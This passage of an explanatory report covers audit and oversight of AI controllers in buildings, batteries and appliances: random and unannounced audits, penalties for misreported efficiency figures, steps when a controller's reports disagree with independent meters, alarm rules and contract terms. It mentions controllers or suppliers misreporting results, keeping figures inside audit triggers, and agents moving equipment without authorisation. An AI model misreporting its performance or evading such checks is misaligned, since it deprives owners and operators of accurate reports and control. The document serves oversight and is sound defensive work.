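These figures hold only if the owner selects buildings at random. The owner will also want to audit buildings with large residuals or suspiciously steady results, and these targeted audits usually find more problems per visit. But they can't be used to estimate how common misreporting is across the fleet, and a supplier that knows what triggers them can keep its figures inside the limits. The owner should therefore count the results of random and targeted audits separately.

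### Making misreporting unprofitable

Most misreports come from faults, and no penalty will stop a sensor from drifting. For deliberate ones, the owner can compare what a supplier gains with what it risks. Suppose a misreport at one site earns the supplier $40,000 in undeserved bonuses. The owner audits one site in ten, and an audit always detects the misreport. Cheating stops paying on average when:

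penalty × 0.1 > $40,000

The penalty must therefore exceed $400,000. This can include the $40,000 that the supplier has to return, leaving a further penalty of $360,000. A contract that only requires repayment deters poorly, because a supplier that misreports at every site would expect to keep nine-tenths of the money.

| Share of sites audited | Misreports that an audit detects | Smallest total penalty that deters |
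|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | All | $400,000 |
| 1 in 10 | Half | $800,000 |
| 1 in 4 | All | $160,000 |
| 1 in 4 | Half | $320,000 |

A small supplier might go bankrupt before paying a penalty ten times the gain, and a court might refuse to enforce a contract term so far above the owner's loss. Honest suppliers will also charge more if an innocent wiring mistake could cost them $400,000. Auditing more sites is often more practical, because it detects more misreports and a smaller penalty is then enough. The owner can also reserve the full penalty for deliberate misreports and require only repayment and a repair when the cause was a fault.

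The threat of losing future business can deter a supplier more than a fine. If the contract lets the owner end the arrangement for every building after a proven deliberate misreport, a supplier that misreports to earn a bonus at one building risks its income from all of them. This deterrent works only if somebody weighs the gains against the risks. A learned controller responds only to what its training score includes, so the penalty has to affect the people who design that score.

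### An audit specification for 600 buildings

The following terms would suit an owner with 600 buildings controlled by AI systems from one supplier. The numbers are a starting point. If a wrong reading could injure people, the owner should check the safety instruments in every building.

| Item | Term |
|---|---|
| Selection | 60 buildings a year by lot, plus up to 15 that the owner picks because of odd results |
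| Notice | None to the supplier or the controller; building operators learn on the morning of the visit |
| Scope | Main instruments, one random week of raw logs, software version, settings and overrides |
| Payment | Flat fee from the owner's audit fund, with a bonus for accuracy |
| Back-checks | 12 of the 60 random audits, by a different firm |
| Publication | Results for every selected building, including refusals |

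Auditing 60 of the 600 buildings at random gives slightly more than a 95% chance of including at least one with a misreport, if 5% of the buildings have one. The owner should draw the list in several batches during the year, because a supplier that saw all 60 names in January would know that the other 540 buildings were safe from audit that year. A building stays in the draw after its audit, so it can be audited again in the same year. The owner also assigns the auditors by lot, from firms that sell nothing else to the supplier. Learning a complicated control system takes time, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn the job. An auditor could therefore stay with the same type of control system for two or three years while the buildings change.

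Audit dates need the same secrecy as unannounced tests, although the building's operators have to let the auditor into the plant rooms safely. If they refuse entry without a good reason, the contract should treat the visit as a failed audit. Otherwise the worst sites can avoid failing by refusing entry, as some of Gujarat's dirtiest plants may have been able to do.

The auditor checks the instruments whose readings determine the bonus against portable ones, then recalculates one week of reported figures from the owner's copy of the log. The auditor also confirms that the software running in the building matches the version in the log, and reruns a few decisions on a copy of the software. If a result looks too good, the auditor can run a short test under changed conditions. The report must include the actual readings, not just ticked boxes, so that a back-checker has something to compare.

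The auditor's fee has to cover a full day of measurements and travel. The owner can ask an engineering firm with no interest in the contract to estimate the cost, then add a modest profit. A bid far below that estimate is a warning sign, as it was in Gujarat. The supplier may contribute to the fund through the contract price, but should have no say in who is paid or when.

**Back-checks.** Twelve back-checks would cover 20% of the random audits, the same share as in Gujarat. If auditors had invented results in a quarter of the buildings, 12 random back-checks would have a 97% chance of including at least one of those buildings. If they had done so in a tenth, the chance would be only 72%, so the owner should combine the results from several years. A plant's efficiency changes with the weather, so two visits ten days apart may give different results even if both auditors were honest. The second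 firm should therefore repeat the comparisons that should give the same result on both visits, such as a meter's error against a reference or the recalculation from the same week's log.

For each building, the owner publishes the reported figure, the auditor's figure and the margin of error, after removing anything that reveals when particular people were in their offices. The owner lists results for randomly chosen and hand-picked buildings separately. The supplier has two weeks to reply to a bad result, and the owner prints the reply next to the auditor's figures. Tenants, other customers and competing suppliers can all use the results, and publication rewards an honest supplier at little cost to the owner.

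## Deciding what to do when the report and the meter disagree

An audit or a residual test can leave the owner with two figures that can't both be right, such as the 150 kW that a controller reported for a chiller and the 190 kW on the owner's submeter. The owner usually has to act before knowing which is wrong. Taum Sauk's operators kept pumping for over two months after learning that their gauges were unreliable. Such a delay is less likely if the owner has decided in advance who does what and how large a gap requires action.

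### Five steps and who decides each one

| Step | Who decides | What the supplier may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Make the equipment safe | Operator on duty | Stop equipment, but not restart it |
| 2. Preserve the records | Owner's IT staff | Suspend updates and hand over logs |
| 3. Check the independent meter | Outside technician | Watch |
| 4. Look for an innocent cause | Owner's engineer | Suggest explanations |
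| 5. Check similar sites | Owner's head of facilities | List the sites with the same software |

The controller shouldn't decide how to handle a disagreement, because it would rely on the disputed readings. The supplier knows the software best, but it may lose a bonus or a customer if the owner switches the controller off. Stopping dangerous equipment is an exception, since whoever notices the danger should act. Clean Power Alliance's *Energy Storage Agreement* (2026), a public electricity buyer's draft contract for grid batteries in California, requires the seller to act promptly if it learns of an imminent risk of injury or damage. The seller may disconnect all or part of the battery and must notify the buyer's emergency contact.

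Until someone resolves the disagreement, the operator should act on the more dangerous reading. If the controller shows a boiler at 80 °C and an independent thermometer shows 95 °C, the operator should treat it as 95 °C. Many disagreements about energy or comfort involve no danger, so this step takes only a minute.

The owner's staff should copy the logs, settings and software before anyone restarts, updates or recalibrates anything. A controller that retrains every night could overwrite the model that produced the disputed figure. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists collecting evidence before shutting down unwanted activity. That order makes sense for software because a shutdown can erase an agent's working memory. The document is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents, but it may also apply to those that use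 them, and it mentions agents that move physical equipment without authorisation. If someone could be hurt, safety has to come first, but an operator can often protect people and preserve the evidence by blocking the controller's commands while leaving its software running.

An outside technician should also check the scaling, circuit and clock of the owner's meter. The owner has a financial interest too, because a lower efficiency figure may save a bonus payment. A wrong clock produces a recognisable pattern. If one clock is an hour behind the other and the chiller's power rises by 100 kW every morning and falls by 100 kW every evening, the readings will differ by 100 kW for an hour twice a day, in opposite directions, but the daily totals will still agree.

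An innocent explanation should imply something the engineer can test. For example, if a wrong transformer ratio caused the 40 kW gap, the gap should halve when the chiller runs at half power, but if constant-speed pumps and fans on the submeter's circuit caused it, the gap should stay the same. The engineer should close the case only when a correction has made the gap disappear or a test has explained it.

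If an installer's mistake caused the disagreement, the owner should check that installer's other sites, and if a software fault caused it, every site with the same version. If nobody finds the cause, the owner can check sites with the same version and a few others at random. Tenants, a grid operator or a regulator may also have relied on the wrong figure, and the owner should tell any who did. The owner should return full control to the software only after the report and the meter have agreed for several days.

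Owners should name the responsible people in advance, because official guidance has not yet settled who is responsible. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying the responsibilities of AI developers, deployers and users as future work. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term the US agencies NIST and CISA now use for AI.) CISA (2026) lists gaps in accountability among the risks of AI agents.

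### Fifty-two false alarms a day

Nobody can follow these steps for every odd reading. An owner who compares reports with meters at 200 sites every 15 minutes makes 200 × 96 = 19,200 comparisons a day. If the errors follow a bell curve and are independent, 0.27% of the comparisons will differ by more than three standard deviations by chance:

19,200 × 0.0027 = 52 false alarms a day

CISA's December 2025 guidance advises operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real ones. If the 200 sites have one real fault a week, staff will see about 360 false alarms for each real one and will probably stop checking them.

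The owner can reduce the number of false alarms by sounding the alarm only when the gap persists. The chance that two consecutive comparisons both exceed the limit is 0.0027², which gives 0.14 false alarms a day, or about one a week. Real faults then take longer to detect. The table gives the average wait for a fault that begins just after a comparison and adds a constant error of five or three standard deviations.

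| Alarm rule | False alarms | Wait for a large fault (5) | Wait for a smaller fault (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One comparison above 3 | 52 a day | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Two in a row above 3 | 1 a week | 31 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| Three in a row above 3 | 1 in 7 years | 47 minutes | 3.5 hours |
| One comparison above 4 | 1.2 a day | 18 minutes | 1.6 hours |

The smaller fault takes longer to detect because random errors push the gap back below the limit about half the time. For such faults, requiring two gaps in a row above the limit works better than raising the limit to four standard deviations, since the wait is about the same and there are far fewer false alarms. An extra alarm for large faults, triggered by any single gap above five standard deviations, would add only one false alarm every three months.

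These figures are optimistic because real errors often last longer than 15 minutes. A sudden change in the weather, for example, can disturb a site's readings for hours. If each chance excess has a 50% probability of continuing into the next comparison, requiring two in a row leaves 26 false alarms a day. The owner would need to require ten in a row to have only one false alarm every ten days, which adds at least two and a quarter hours to the wait. A rule is therefore worth trying on a few months of past data before the owner adopts it.

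Persistence rules, which raise an alarm only when a disagreement appears in consecutive readings, can miss intermittent faults. If a pump runs only in alternate 15-minute intervals, an error in its reported power may never appear twice in a row, but comparing daily totals would reveal it. When dozens of sites raise alarms in the same minute, the alarms probably share a cause, such as a network failure, and staff can treat them as one incident.

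This delay is unacceptable where a wrong reading could injure someone, so that equipment still needs a separate shutdown that acts immediately.

### What the agencies recommend

The December 2025 guidance is voluntary and addresses operators of critical infrastructure, but much of it would suit an ordinary building. CISA and its partners recommend:

- thresholds for returning to non-AI control, for example when the AI's output falls below performance or safety limits
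- points at which a person can intervene when AI is changing the control logic, based on safety thresholds, alternative sensor readings or changes in the equipment's state
- a separate identity for the AI in logs, distinct from the identities of people and other machines
- caution when AI directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them

Giving the controller its own account takes almost no effort and can save days of investigation. If the controller uses a technician's account and a thermostat's correction changes at 2 a.m., investigators can't tell from the log whether the technician or the software changed it.

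The guidance also recommends training staff to check AI output against other sources, including vibration sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. But it doesn't specify who should own or calibrate the sensors, how their data should reach the operator, or how large a disagreement should trigger intervention. A second thermometer that reports through the supplier's software would seem to meet the recommendation, even though the supplier could change its readings. Owners have to add the independence requirement and the thresholds themselves. For example, a building could return to its old controls if the reported supply water temperature differs from an independent sensor's reading by more than 1 °C for half an hour.

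In May 2026 CISA and five partner agencies published further guidance on AI agents. TinyFish quotes its advice to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". When the report and the meter disagree, this favours returning early to simple control wherever that is safe and adds little cost.

### Reverting, capping or running on

The owner can return to simple control, limit what the controller may do, or let it continue under closer checks. The choice depends mainly on what would happen if the worse reading were true.

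| System | Run on with closer checks | Cap the controller | Revert or stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office building | Only the energy figure is in doubt | Water or room temperature is in doubt | Boiler temperature is in doubt |
| Grid battery | Metered energy is off by a few per cent | State of charge is in doubt | Cell temperature is in doubt |
| Home appliance | It uses more electricity than the app shows | Rarely possible for a household | Food is too warm, or a heater overheats |

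Reverting to a building's old control rules achieves little if they use the same faulty thermostat. A cap on commands can work even when nobody knows which sensor is wrong. At DeepMind's chiller plant, where two sensors differed by 2 °F, the managers wanted the water at or below 45 °F, and the controller set the chiller to 47 °F. With that setting capped at 45 °F, the water would have been at 45 °F if the chiller's sensor was right and 43 °F if the pipe's sensor was right. The cap might have wasted some energy, but the water would have stayed within the limit either way. The building system, not the controller, has to enforce such a cap.

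Suddenly disconnecting a battery can leave the grid short of power and the owner facing a penalty, so when only the state of charge is in doubt, it is often better to keep the battery running within a narrower range of charge. Suppose a 100-megawatt-hour battery reports that it is 60% full, while an estimate from independent meter data gives 50%. If the owner keeps the reported charge between 15% and 85%, a ten-point error in either direction leaves the true charge between 5% and 95%. This reduces the usable energy from 100 to 70 megawatt-hours, so the owner must promise the grid less. Doubt about cell temperature is more serious because of the risk of fire. In that case, the operator should stop charging and discharging but keep the cooling system on, since an idle battery still holds energy.

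A household has no engineer on duty, so its options should be simple. If a refrigerator's app shows 4 °C but a thermometer inside shows 9 °C, the owner can move the food, switch off the smart mode and see whether the ordinary thermostat does better. If a heater gets too hot, the owner should unplug it. If the only problem is that a plug-in meter shows higher electricity use than the app, the household can keep using the appliance and complain to the maker or a consumer organisation. Before buying an appliance, households would do well to check that it works without its app or an internet connection.

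Reverting is possible only if the old controls still work and someone knows how to use them. In a SANS Institute survey, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours (cited in OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, as reported by The IT Nerd, 2026, in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*). CISA and its partners warn that staff may lose manual skills if they rely heavily on AI. An owner can run the building on the old rules for one randomly chosen day a month to give staff practice and collect fresh measurements for the savings baseline.

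### Contract terms that settle disputes beforehand

Electricity buyers have long experience of disputed meters, and their contracts are a useful model.

The contract should specify which meter prevails. SCPPA (2026), a model contract from a group of public utilities in Southern California, bases payment on the seller's sealed meter. The buyer may install check meters, whose readings help correct the bills if the seller's meter fails or a test finds it off by more than 1%. An owner with an AI controller would do better to make the independent meter the main one. The 1% limit suits a single electricity meter but is too tight for a calculated figure such as chiller efficiency, which had an uncertainty of 3.7% in the earlier example.

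SCPPA also gives the seller live access to the buyer's check meters. An owner with a learned controller should keep live check-meter readings away from the controller, but can share the readings with the supplier a month later and bar their use in training.

Clean Power Alliance requires independent third parties to test the main meter every year and whenever the buyer reasonably asks. The buyer gets seven days' notice and may attend. SCPPA lets the buyer audit the seller's records on 14 days' notice, and the seller must keep them for at least four years after the final payment or the end of the contract, whichever is later. Two weeks' notice is enough for auditing old invoices, but the contract also needs to allow unannounced tests of the controller.

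Repayment terms should cover errors with an unknown start date. Suppose a faulty meter has been overcharging the owner by $400 a day, and the last test was 300 days ago. Clean Power Alliance's contract assumes the error lasted half that time, for a refund of $60,000, while SCPPA's assumes a third, for a refund of $40,000. If the error is equally likely to have begun on any day, assuming half refunds the full overcharge on average, and assuming a third refunds only two-thirds of it. Both contracts use the actual start date if it is known, and daily comparisons with an independent meter can establish it. Under a sample clause on Law Insider, a collection of contract wording, the parties use the best available information if the backup meter is also wrong. If they can't agree on the period, they assume half the time since the last test or 180 days, whichever is shorter.

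Clean Power Alliance's terms let the buyer withhold the disputed part of a bill but require it to pay the rest on time. Once the dispute is resolved, whichever side owes money must pay it within five business days, with interest. The right to dispute a bill normally ends after 12 months, so an owner with similar terms can't leave all the checking until the contract expires. Under SCPPA's terms, the seller also pays for the audit if the audit finds an overpayment of more than 5% of the bills reviewed.

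Finally, the contract should require notice of software changes. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that a vendor's model update can change an AI tool's behaviour without changing anything in the configuration records that a US grid security standard requires, so the utility may never notice. An owner could require 14 days' notice of ordinary updates, same-day notice of urgent security fixes, and the right to restore the previous version. If a controller retrains nightly, advance notice of every change is impractical, but the supplier can log each retraining and give notice before changing the training score, the inputs or the range of permitted commands. CISA and its partners also recommend that the supplier disclose any sign that its AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, and that the operator control when AI features are switched off.
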